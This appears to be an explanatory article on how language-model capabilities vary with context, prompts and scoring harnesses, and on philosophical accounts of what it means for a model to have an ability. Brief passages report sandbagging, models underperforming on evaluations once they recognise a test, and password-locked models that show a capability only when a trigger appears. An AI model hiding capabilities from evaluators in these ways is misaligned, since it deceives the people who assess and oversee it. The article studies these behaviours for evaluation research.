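# Context-bounded and cross-contextual capabilities in language models, and how to tell them apart

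## What makes a capability depend on context?

A language model's capability is context-bounded if the model shows it only in a limited set of the contexts in which someone could reasonably pose the task. It is cross-contextual if the model shows it at a similar level across a wide, stated range of those contexts. Context means everything the model receives besides the problem itself: instructions, examples, format, persona, earlier conversation and unrelated text. The distinction affects how to interpret any test score, because testers usually fix one context and users bring many others.

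### Models, prompts and tests

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to build up an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network.

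Most current models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun that refers to it. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a given input. Changing the prompt changes the activations but not the weights. So if a model solves a problem in one context and fails on it in another, and the difference isn't due to luck or scoring errors, the context has caused the same weights to perform a different computation.

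A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. Many services place a system prompt before it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines a system prompt as instructions and background information that the model receives before a user begins. Few-shot examples are solved problems that the tester puts in the prompt before the new problem.

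A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Prompting for one with a phrase as short as "let's think step by step" can markedly improve performance on reasoning tasks, which *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites as a hint that tiny edits can activate latent capabilities. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers now train current reasoning models to work step by step, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) designed for this purpose. Training can thus make an ability that once depended on a phrase in the prompt available without it.

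A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The harness is the procedure for running them: the prompt template, the order of the answer options, and the way software reads and scores the model's answers. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a string with gaps for the individual problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that running one template twice tests only whether the computation repeats. Testing the measurement itself requires varying the wording, the answer order, the examples or the conversation history. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples and, unlike a prompt, changes its weights.

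### A matter of degree

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of "capability" in the field. In practice, researchers say a model has a capability when it does well on a sample of tasks that seem to require it, so their conclusion depends on which tasks they choose. For example, teams testing different questions have drawn different conclusions about whether language models can reason about what people believe.

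One remedy they discuss is to state which inputs a claim covers. They write this as f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g, where f is the model, g is the function a perfect performer would compute, and A is the set of inputs on which the two closely agree. For example, "the model can add" becomes "the model matches addition on whole numbers".

For a given task and set C of contexts, let s(c) be the share of problems that the model solves in context c. The capability is cross-contextual over C if s(c) stays near one level, well above guessing, for every c in C. The level must be well above guessing because a model that guesses in every context is also consistent. The capability is context-bounded over C if s(c) is high in a few contexts and much lower in the others. Neither definition has a sharp threshold, and most real cases fall in the wide range between complete absence and robust presence, which Anwar and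 colleagues call "partially present". The classification also depends on C, so it can change even when the model doesn't. For example, an ability that holds up across fifty English phrasings is cross-contextual over those phrasings, but may be context-bounded once C includes Tamil.

C also needs a limit on how much help a prompt can give, because a prompt that spells out the whole method supplies part of the ability. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add, and can then multiply because the prompt explains and demonstrates how to build multiplication out of additions. It is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one. This is why the definition includes the word "reasonably", though two careful testers may well disagree about how much help is reasonable.

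Both labels describe a pattern of scores, not what inside the model produces it. Much of the literature uses other terms. A latent or hidden capability is one that the model has but does not show under the prompts tried so far, a definition that depends on a philosophical account of what it means to have an ability. A model is prompt-sensitive, or brittle, if its answers or scores change when someone changes the prompt but not the question. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or a small amount of training. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. Context-boundedness instead refers to unevenness within a single task.

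### Capability and propensity

A model may also score badly because of what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensities" to mean systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases or stylistic preferences. They imagine a system that assigns staff to tasks poorly because it skews its assignments by gender or age, even though it could assign them optimally when those factors are absent.

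Their formal contrast is that more capability always helps, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For capability they take a standard model from psychological testing, in which the probability of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the item and a the steepness of the curve. P only ever rises with θ. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

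P = K · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the model does well on the item, and K scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the capability formula. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best, but a model that does the arithmetic correctly can still miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

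To test the scheme, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions easy enough that lack of skill would not decide the outcome, and pushed six families of models towards either extreme of each propensity. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends using system prompts to make such shifts, on a scale from −3 to +3. A system prompt is part of the context, so changing it can lower a model's score by shifting a propensity while leaving the underlying skill intact.

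Whether unreliability is a propensity or a limit on capability is less clear. The Code of Practice on the Future of Life Institute site lists "lack of performance reliability" among propensities. Under the scheme of Anwar and colleagues, an ability that appears only some of the time is a partial capability. They note that a benchmark score doesn't distinguish between a model that couldn't do the task and one that misread what the user wanted, so the score can't settle the question. They add that safety fine-tuning often suppresses an ability, which then doesn't show up in the score either.

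### Five kinds of change

A tester can change five kinds of context: wording and format; unrelated surrounding text; framing, persona and stated purpose; earlier conversation; and language or other form of presentation.

Small edits to wording and format have been studied the longest. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four families of models many variants of questions from six datasets and measured how often each model gave its most common answer across the variants of a question. This consistency was 0.91 when the instruction was paraphrased, 0.81 when the layout changed, and 0.41 when the answer options were reordered. Models differed in which edits affected them most, and opinion questions were less stable than factual ones, so Kamal and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, dataset and kind of change,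 and that no single score captures it. Effects on accuracy can be just as large. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reports swings of up to 30 points depending on the character that separates few-shot examples, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat. That model dates from 2023, so its gap doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems.

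The damage is easier to miss when the surrounding text is unrelated. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that overall accuracy usually barely moves, while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Framing covers the role a prompt assigns ("you are an experienced cardiologist") and the purpose it states. Expert personas do little to improve accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and describes the effects on benchmark scores as small, uneven and hard to predict. Personas affect style more. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found small overall differences, but the answers sounded more expert and were less direct and harder to read. These changes helped with medical and psychological advice and often hurt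 plain explanations. Much of a persona's effect thus looks like a change in propensity rather than capability. A stated or guessed purpose may matter more. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and define sandbagging as performing below a model's capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny.

Earlier conversation causes some of the largest drops in performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the model first gets only the question of when he will be ready, and the numbers arrive in later turns. Across 15 models and six kinds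 of task, average performance fell from about 90 percent to 65 percent. Best-case performance fell only a little, and most of the loss came from a wider gap between good and bad runs. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in these conversations because the interaction breaks down, not because they lack capability. When a mediator rewrites the user's scattered messages as one explicit instruction, much of the loss disappears. But the mediator turns the conversation back into something close to the single message on which models already did well, so it locates the failure without making the models better at conversation. A model's score on complete instructions is also a poor predictor of how much it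 loses when the instructions come in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) ranked five models on both measures, and the rankings did not match. Newer models have the problem too. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose tests include GPT 5.1 and 5.5, had users change their request partway through and found relative drops of up to roughly 30 percent, with the largest for DeepSeek V3.2 on a database task.

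Language is the most familiar change in the form of presentation. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same questions about the same passages, changing only the language of the passage. Answer quality fell by 0.077 on average over 16 languages compared with English, and by more in languages with fewer digital resources. The size of such gaps depends on how hard the task is. *XLGoBench* (2026) sets the same algorithmic problems in several languages. Models score near 100 percent in every language on simple problems, and gaps appear only at intermediate difficulty, so testing only simple problems would make the ability look cross-contextual.

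Presenting text as an image has a similar effect. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models given text this way write much shorter answers and skip the step-by-step work, and that light fine-tuning raises their accuracy to the level for ordinary text. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with images and found that accuracy fell by 13.5 points for one image and around 20 for several. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra length of the input does not explain the loss.

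### Two models, three contexts

Suppose a tester gives two models the same arithmetic problems in three contexts. The figures are invented.

| | With worked examples | As a bare question | Late in a conversation | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 32% | 50.7% | 30% |
| Model B | 60% | 58% | 61% | 59.7% | 58% |

Across these contexts, model A's capability is context-bounded and model B's is cross-contextual. Model A has the higher best score, 90 to 61, but model B has the higher mean and the higher worst score. Which model is more capable therefore depends on the range of contexts and the purpose. Model A is the better choice for a company that will always present its problems with the same worked examples, while model B is better for a public chatbot, whose users seldom write worked examples. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do a dangerous thing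 at all has reason to look at the best score, because a determined user will search for the context that produces it.

The mean also depends on an assumption about who will use the models and how, because it gives each context equal weight. Suppose a share w of real use comes with worked examples, and the rest splits evenly between the other two contexts. A then averages 90w + 31(1 − w) and B averages 60w + 59.5(1 − w), so A's average is higher than B's once w passes about 0.49.

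Mizrahi and colleagues similarly match each kind of score to a use. They recommend the best score for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into an application, but warn that the winning prompt should be checked on fresh questions. They recommend the average for a company presenting a new model. For a platform with many uses, they multiply the best score by one minus the gap between best and average, which gives about 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B. *CreditAudit* (2026) reports both average and fluctuation and lets the choice of model depend on the application. Repeated testing is needed to tell how much of a fluctuation is chance. Real models can have a larger gap between best and average than the invented A. On a rhyming task that Mizrahi and colleagues ran with many paraphrases of the instruction, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for the highest best score, at 0.74, but averaged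 0.17 and 0.15 over all the paraphrases.

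## Can a model have a capability that it does not show?

Falcon-Instruct-7b rhymed well with the best wording of the instruction but poorly on average. The model may have been able to rhyme all along, with most wordings failing to bring this out, but testers can observe only its behavior. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what it takes for a model to have an ability. Most of them allow for abilities that a model doesn't show, but they disagree about which cases count, especially when the prompt gives a lot of help or when training has taught the model to refuse.

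### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (the knowledge or capacity a system has) from performance (what it does with that competence on a given occasion). Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a long sentence, and lapses of attention and memory explain these errors better than ignorance of grammar does.

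Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that anyone comparing machines with people must distinguish competence from performance. Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. A fair test can also confirm that a capability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for spoken English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

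In both cases, the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested for the ability again. Firestone's machine counterpart to Nim comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance, and Firestone found nothing in the test that could explain the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for language models as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers often ask whether a good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom whether a bad score hides competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of hidden competence from false-belief tests, in which a model must predict what a character with a mistaken belief will do. A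 base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the test's format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

### Task demands

An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability the tester wants to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such demands lower the performance of 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They paired tests of the same ability that differ in their demands.

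In one pair of tests, the model had to write the answer in one and only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives in the other. In a typical problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50 and the chair $11.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer for the coat. Suppose a model gives "$1.50" a probability of 8 percent, "$3" 5 percent, and an irrelevant continuation 40 percent. It passes the choice test but usually fails the writing test, although both use the same probabilities.

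In the other pair, Hu and Frank either asked the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, or compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves ("Rachelle had bought that chair" against "Rachelle had bought that chairs"). Models generally did better on the less demanding tests. The gap was smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction but not for problems like the chair and coat. In one family of models, Pythia, the gap stayed fairly flat as the models grew. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points in its training, its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

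A less demanding test isn't always better. On the chair-and-coat problems, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd third answers to both. Their slight preference for the right answer may show only that the tempting one didn't influence them. Hu and Frank also cite work in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were unusually misleading.

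Millière and Rathkopf describe two other obstacles. The first is limited computation. An experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated rounds was asked what was too big when someone needed larger jars to make lamps from glow sticks. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more, though neither its weights nor the question had changed. The second is interference inside the network. Small networks learning to add on a clock face can form a general method while memorised answers still keep their scores on new sums low.

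It can be hard to tell which parts of a task are auxiliary. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models did as well as people or better on such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the alphabet, saw scores fall and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. But stepping through the alphabet is also part of solving the puzzle, and anyone free to call any hard part of a task auxiliary can excuse every failure. The claim needs a test like the one used for Nim, which would remove the counting and check whether the model gets the analogies right.

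### Success without competence

Good scores can mislead too. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum. They add that a model with a general method would be competent even if no human adds that way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more broadly that systems with very different internal organisation can produce the same outputs, so good output is only part of the evidence for a competence.

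Inflated test scores are common. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT, an early language model, scored well on a test of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists other causes of inflated scores, including test questions that were in the training data and "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions.

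*Position* (2025), which argues that AI testing needs an explicit theory of capability, describes a model from educational testing that covers both kinds of error. A test-taker either has the skills that question i requires or lacks them, and

P(correct) = 1 − s<sub>i</sub> with the skills, and g<sub>i</sub> without them.

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the chance of a slip, where a model has the skills but answers wrongly, and g<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a model without the skills answers correctly. A task demand raises s and a shortcut raises g. Suppose a confusing format raises s to 0.75 on a question with four options, where guessing gives g = 0.25. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.25 whether or not the model has the skills, so the score gives no information about them.

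### A function or a mechanism

If a capability is always relative to a stated set of inputs, as in the notation of Anwar and colleagues, the rhyming model has the capability over prompts with the best wording but not over the full set of wordings. There is no further question about whether it can "really" rhyme, and a latent capability is just a capability over inputs that nobody has tried. This makes claims about capabilities easy to test, but the account does not by itself distinguish a wording that brings out an ability from a prompt that contains the answers, because the model does well with both.

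Anwar and colleagues also consider defining a capability as a function that some part of the network carries out. Under this definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit that adds, even if that circuit is never active. This suits someone who worries about what later training might bring out. The definition is hard to apply because the methods for finding circuits still have technical problems. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that researchers can decode a circuit that contributes little to what the network does, so finding one may not establish that the model has the capability.

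A third proposal by Anwar and colleagues borrows from psychometrics, the measurement of human abilities. It treats capabilities as the hidden factors that best explain why some models do better than others across many questions. The method needs a population of models, so it is less suited to testing whether a particular model has an ability it isn't showing. The factors may also not correspond to anything people would recognise as an ability.

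### One reasonable prompt

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. The paper uses this distinction in experiments on models trained to do well only when the prompt contains a password.

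Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable because it contains no vocabulary. If the model now translates "fenêtre" as "window", the pairing must come from its weights. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because the model can copy the answer from it.

If a reasonable prompt would elicit a capability but an auditor doesn't know that prompt, the capability is hidden from the auditor, though perhaps not from someone else. One successful prompt shows that a model has a capability, but it is hard to show that a model lacks one because someone may always find a better prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out abilities that no prompt reveals but that fine-tuning could easily elicit. This omission matters when users can download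 a model and train it themselves.

Many prompts fall between the translator and the dictionary. Suppose a prompt gives five French words with their translations. It can supply at most five answers, so if the model goes on to translate a thousand other words correctly, it already had the vocabulary and the examples only made the task clear. Testers can check this by scoring the model only on words whose translations are not in the prompt. A model that depends on the dictionary will fail on those words.

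This check works because vocabulary consists largely of separate facts. When an ability follows a rule, however, examples in the prompt can teach the rule. Suppose a prompt shows twenty messages in an invented code, and the model then decodes new ones. The answers weren't in the prompt, but the model didn't know the code beforehand either. It already had the ability to work out a code from examples.

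Anwar and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, using instructional material in its prompt. A person may need several weeks to learn to do the same. Gemini's success depended on both the material and its existing ability to learn from such material, so it would be odd to say that it could translate into Kalamang before it received the material. When a prompt contains many worked examples, then, whether they select an existing ability or supply a new one depends partly on which ability the tester means.

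### What the model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start from the view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else, including the prompt and the method of picking words, as background conditions. On this view, changing the prompt does not change what the model can do.

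Harding and Sharadin object that this view counts coincidental successes as capabilities. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't done the addition. Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow from the conditional analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

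They call this "trying" for short and don't claim that models have a will. They propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should alter its answer, and rewording the request as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A wrong answer can still be an attempt at addition. But if the model is instructed to output 57, replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so the output doesn't count as an attempt.

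Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by giving it many problems under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that were not attempts, and scoring the rest. Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums under one prompt, attempts 600 and gets 570 right. Its ordinary score is 57 percent, but it succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts. If it had attempted only 12 and got 11 right, its success rate would be almost as high but would be much weaker evidence of the capability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of problems.

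The test works less well for models whose answers vary with wording. If a model answers 57 to one wording of a sum and 58 to another, its output has changed when it shouldn't have, so neither answer counts as an attempt. Yet the model may have been adding both times and made a mistake. Discarding such answers removes the failures that show how much an ability depends on wording. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, and note that it doesn't work for every task. In translation, for example, any change to the input may matter. They expect that some cases will require looking inside the model.

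Separating attempts from successes helps explain what different prompts do. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples help get a model to attempt the right task, while a chain of thought makes success more likely once it does. Safety training mostly reduces attempts at harmful tasks and leaves the underlying skill intact. Models may also leave an ability unused for reasons unrelated to safety. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) studied solutions that break ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones. When the prompt explicitly asked for them, three models produced them in 80 to 87 percent of trials. This shows that the models had the ability, but 30 trials per model are too few to show much about how it varies.

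Harding and Sharadin also recommend comparing models by their results in the conditions where each does best. Giving every model the same prompt may obstruct one more than another, just as a spoken test would obstruct a chimpanzee. They exclude prompts under which a model succeeds only by repeating information it has just received. Like any ranking by best scores, this method can favour context-bounded models, and it favours models whose testers search hardest for a good prompt.

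### The accounts on the same cases

The table applies the accounts to four examples. In the last case, safety training has worked so well that no prompt makes the model write hate speech.

| Case | Matches the right answers over a domain | Contains the mechanism | Succeeds under a reasonable prompt | Would succeed if it tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates French only when told to imitate a translator | Yes, for prompts with that instruction | Yes, if part of the network stores the word pairs | Yes | Yes |
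| Translates French only with a dictionary in the prompt | Yes, for prompts with the dictionary | No, it contains a way to look words up | No | Probably not |
| Answers 57 to 23 + 34 because the prompt says to output 57 | Only for that sum | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Never writes hate speech under any prompt | No | Yes, if the mechanism survived the training | No | Unclear |

The "probably not" depends on a further test, in which a tester swaps two entries in the dictionary. If the model's answers swap as well, the model is looking words up, and that task explains its output better than translation does.

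The accounts differ most on the model that never writes hate speech, and people can reasonably want different answers depending on how the model will be released. A company that offers it only through its own website cares about what prompts can make it write, while someone deciding whether to publish the weights should care about any remaining mechanism for producing hate speech.

### Objections from the philosophy of ability

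The hate-speech case closely resembles an old objection to the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) recounts Keith Lehrer's example of a man who has a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so the conditional is true of him. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one.

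Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem for their account. If training had removed every attempt at hate speech, people would want to say that it had removed the ability, even if a model that tried would still succeed. Their reply uses an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), on which someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. *Abilities* points out that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, which the amendment leaves unexplained. For language models, Harding and Sharadin can say more specifically that an action is available to the extent that the model gives a high probability to the texts that would carry it out. That probability varies with the prompt, however, so showing that an action is unavailable everywhere is as hard as showing that no reasonable prompt would make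 it available.

Another objection to the conditional analysis is that people with an ability sometimes try and fail. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to putt. Defenders reply that she lacked the specific ability to sink that ball at that moment but kept the general ability to sink such putts. Claims about models are usually about general abilities, which is why Harding and Sharadin require reliable success over many problems.

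The reverse case is a lucky success. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He argues that when she hits it, she was able to hit it on that throw, but he assumes everyone agrees that a single hit doesn't show a general ability. At those odds, she has a 63 percent chance of at least one hit in a thousand throws (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). A model can easily make a thousand attempts, so a rare success may matter if the user can recognise it. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability depend on the capability, and note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be a concern.

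Conditionals also fail when something outside the thing interferes. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Harding and Sharadin apply the same reasoning to a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. They say the model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it. The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects to this reasoning when it is applied to people. He argues that if something outside a person's control would stop them from acting, there is an ordinary sense in which they can't act. Both descriptions can be right, as long as it is clear whether the claim is about the model or the whole product.

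Romy Jaster's "success view", also in *Abilities*, replaces the single conditional with a proportion: an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high share of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. A golfer who misses a putt can therefore still have the ability to make it, while a lucky throw is not enough to establish an ability. But the judgment now depends on which situations count as relevant, much as a judgment about a model's capability depends on the choice of contexts. Simon Kittle adds that an ability can be more or less "global". A tennis player who can serve only in still air, on a good court and without distractions has the ability to serve, but it is a local one, and a context-bounded capability is local in the same way.

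## Does the score change because of the model or because of the test?

Before calling an ability context-bounded, a tester should check that the low scores come from wrong answers. Software marks the answers on most benchmarks, and it sometimes marks correct ones as wrong. If it makes this mistake more often with some prompts than others, the score will vary with the prompt even when the model's answers are equally good. This explains much of the reported variation in average scores, though answers to individual questions still change with the prompt when the marking is accurate.

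### How a correct answer loses its mark

A program that marks written answers has to find the answer in the model's text and compare it with a reference answer. It usually finds the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "whatever follows 'Final answer:'". Either step can fail. The model may write "The answer is 2" where the pattern expects "Final answer: 2", or the program may find "2.00" and treat it as different from "2$".

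Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the two kinds of failure separately for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They compared the program's marks with those of a large language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5 percent of the time on a sample. On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30 points to bad marking, 29 of them because the program couldn't find the model's answer. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B almost always used the requested format but lost 29 points because its answers didn't match the reference closely enough. Wordiness often caused this problem. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36.

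Larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors, but even the strongest still make some. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning competition, compares answers by position, so one missing line can cause a whole row of correct answers to be marked wrong. A less strict parser (the code that finds the answer) raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Some failures are specific to certain models. In *ABCD* (2026), the main search patterns worked on about 98 percent of outputs for most models but only 70 to 80 percent for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting errors such as missing spaces.

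Many harnesses calculate how probable the model makes each answer option and count the most probable one as its answer, without using any text the model generates. This is called likelihood scoring, and it is the default in widely used evaluation code.

### One question, marked two ways

Suppose the question is "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?" and the options are A. chickens, B. dogs, C. frogs and D. turtles. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example. The marking rules below come from *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), and the probabilities are invented.

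For a written answer, the prompt lists the options and asks for the letter only. The model may write up to eight tokens (words or pieces of words). The program converts them to capitals and looks for A, B, C or D standing alone. When the correct answer is B (dogs), it marks "B" correct and "Dogs" wrong, because "Dogs" contains no standalone letter. If the model writes "A dog", the program matches the article "A" and records option A (chickens).

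For likelihood scoring, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The model never sees the options. The harness takes each option in turn as a possible continuation and averages the logarithms of its token probabilities:

score = (1/m) · [ln p(t<sub>1</sub>) + … + ln p(t<sub>m</sub>)]

Here m is the number of tokens in the option, and each probability is conditional on the preceding text. Averaging keeps long options from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

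| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| chickens | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| dogs | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| frogs | 0.005 | −5.30 | −5.30 |
| turtles | 0.002 for "turt", 0.9 for "les" | −6.32 | −3.16 |

The harness picks "turtles" because "les" is nearly certain after "turt", which raises the average across the word's tokens. If it used the sum, it would pick "chickens", a word that often appears near "eggs". Neither result is much evidence of whether the model has learned that dogs don't lay eggs, especially as the question refers to "these animals" and the prompt doesn't list any. The same model might well write "B" if the prompt included the options.

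Another version of likelihood scoring shows the model the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token of its reply. This is unreliable when the model would have started with "Sure" or "The". In *My Answer is C* (2024), the most probable letter differed from the written choice on 51.4 percent of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, whose accuracy was 34.9 percent by first token and 41.0 percent by text. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a gap between the two accuracies of 20 points for Gemma-7b-Inst and less than half a point for Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, so the choice of method can change which model looks better.

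These results seem to conflict with Hu and Frank's finding that comparing probabilities was the less demanding test. But they studied models for which producing the answer was often the hard part. A model trained for conversation can easily answer with a letter, and may be less suited to continuing a bare question with the name of an animal.

### Letting another model do the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much prompt sensitivity remains when answers are marked by meaning. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They marked the answers with the usual automatic methods where available, which for multiple-choice questions meant likelihood scoring. They also marked them using a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

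On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90 percent and the standard deviation was about half a point, so the best and worst of the 12 templates can differ by only about two points. (The paper's text gives the range as 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation and may be a slip for 0.017.) Four of the templates label the options with numbers instead of letters. Under likelihood scoring, that change alone could reverse the ranking of the four open models.

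To compare rankings, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. It is 1 when the rankings are identical. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Usual method | Judge |
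|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

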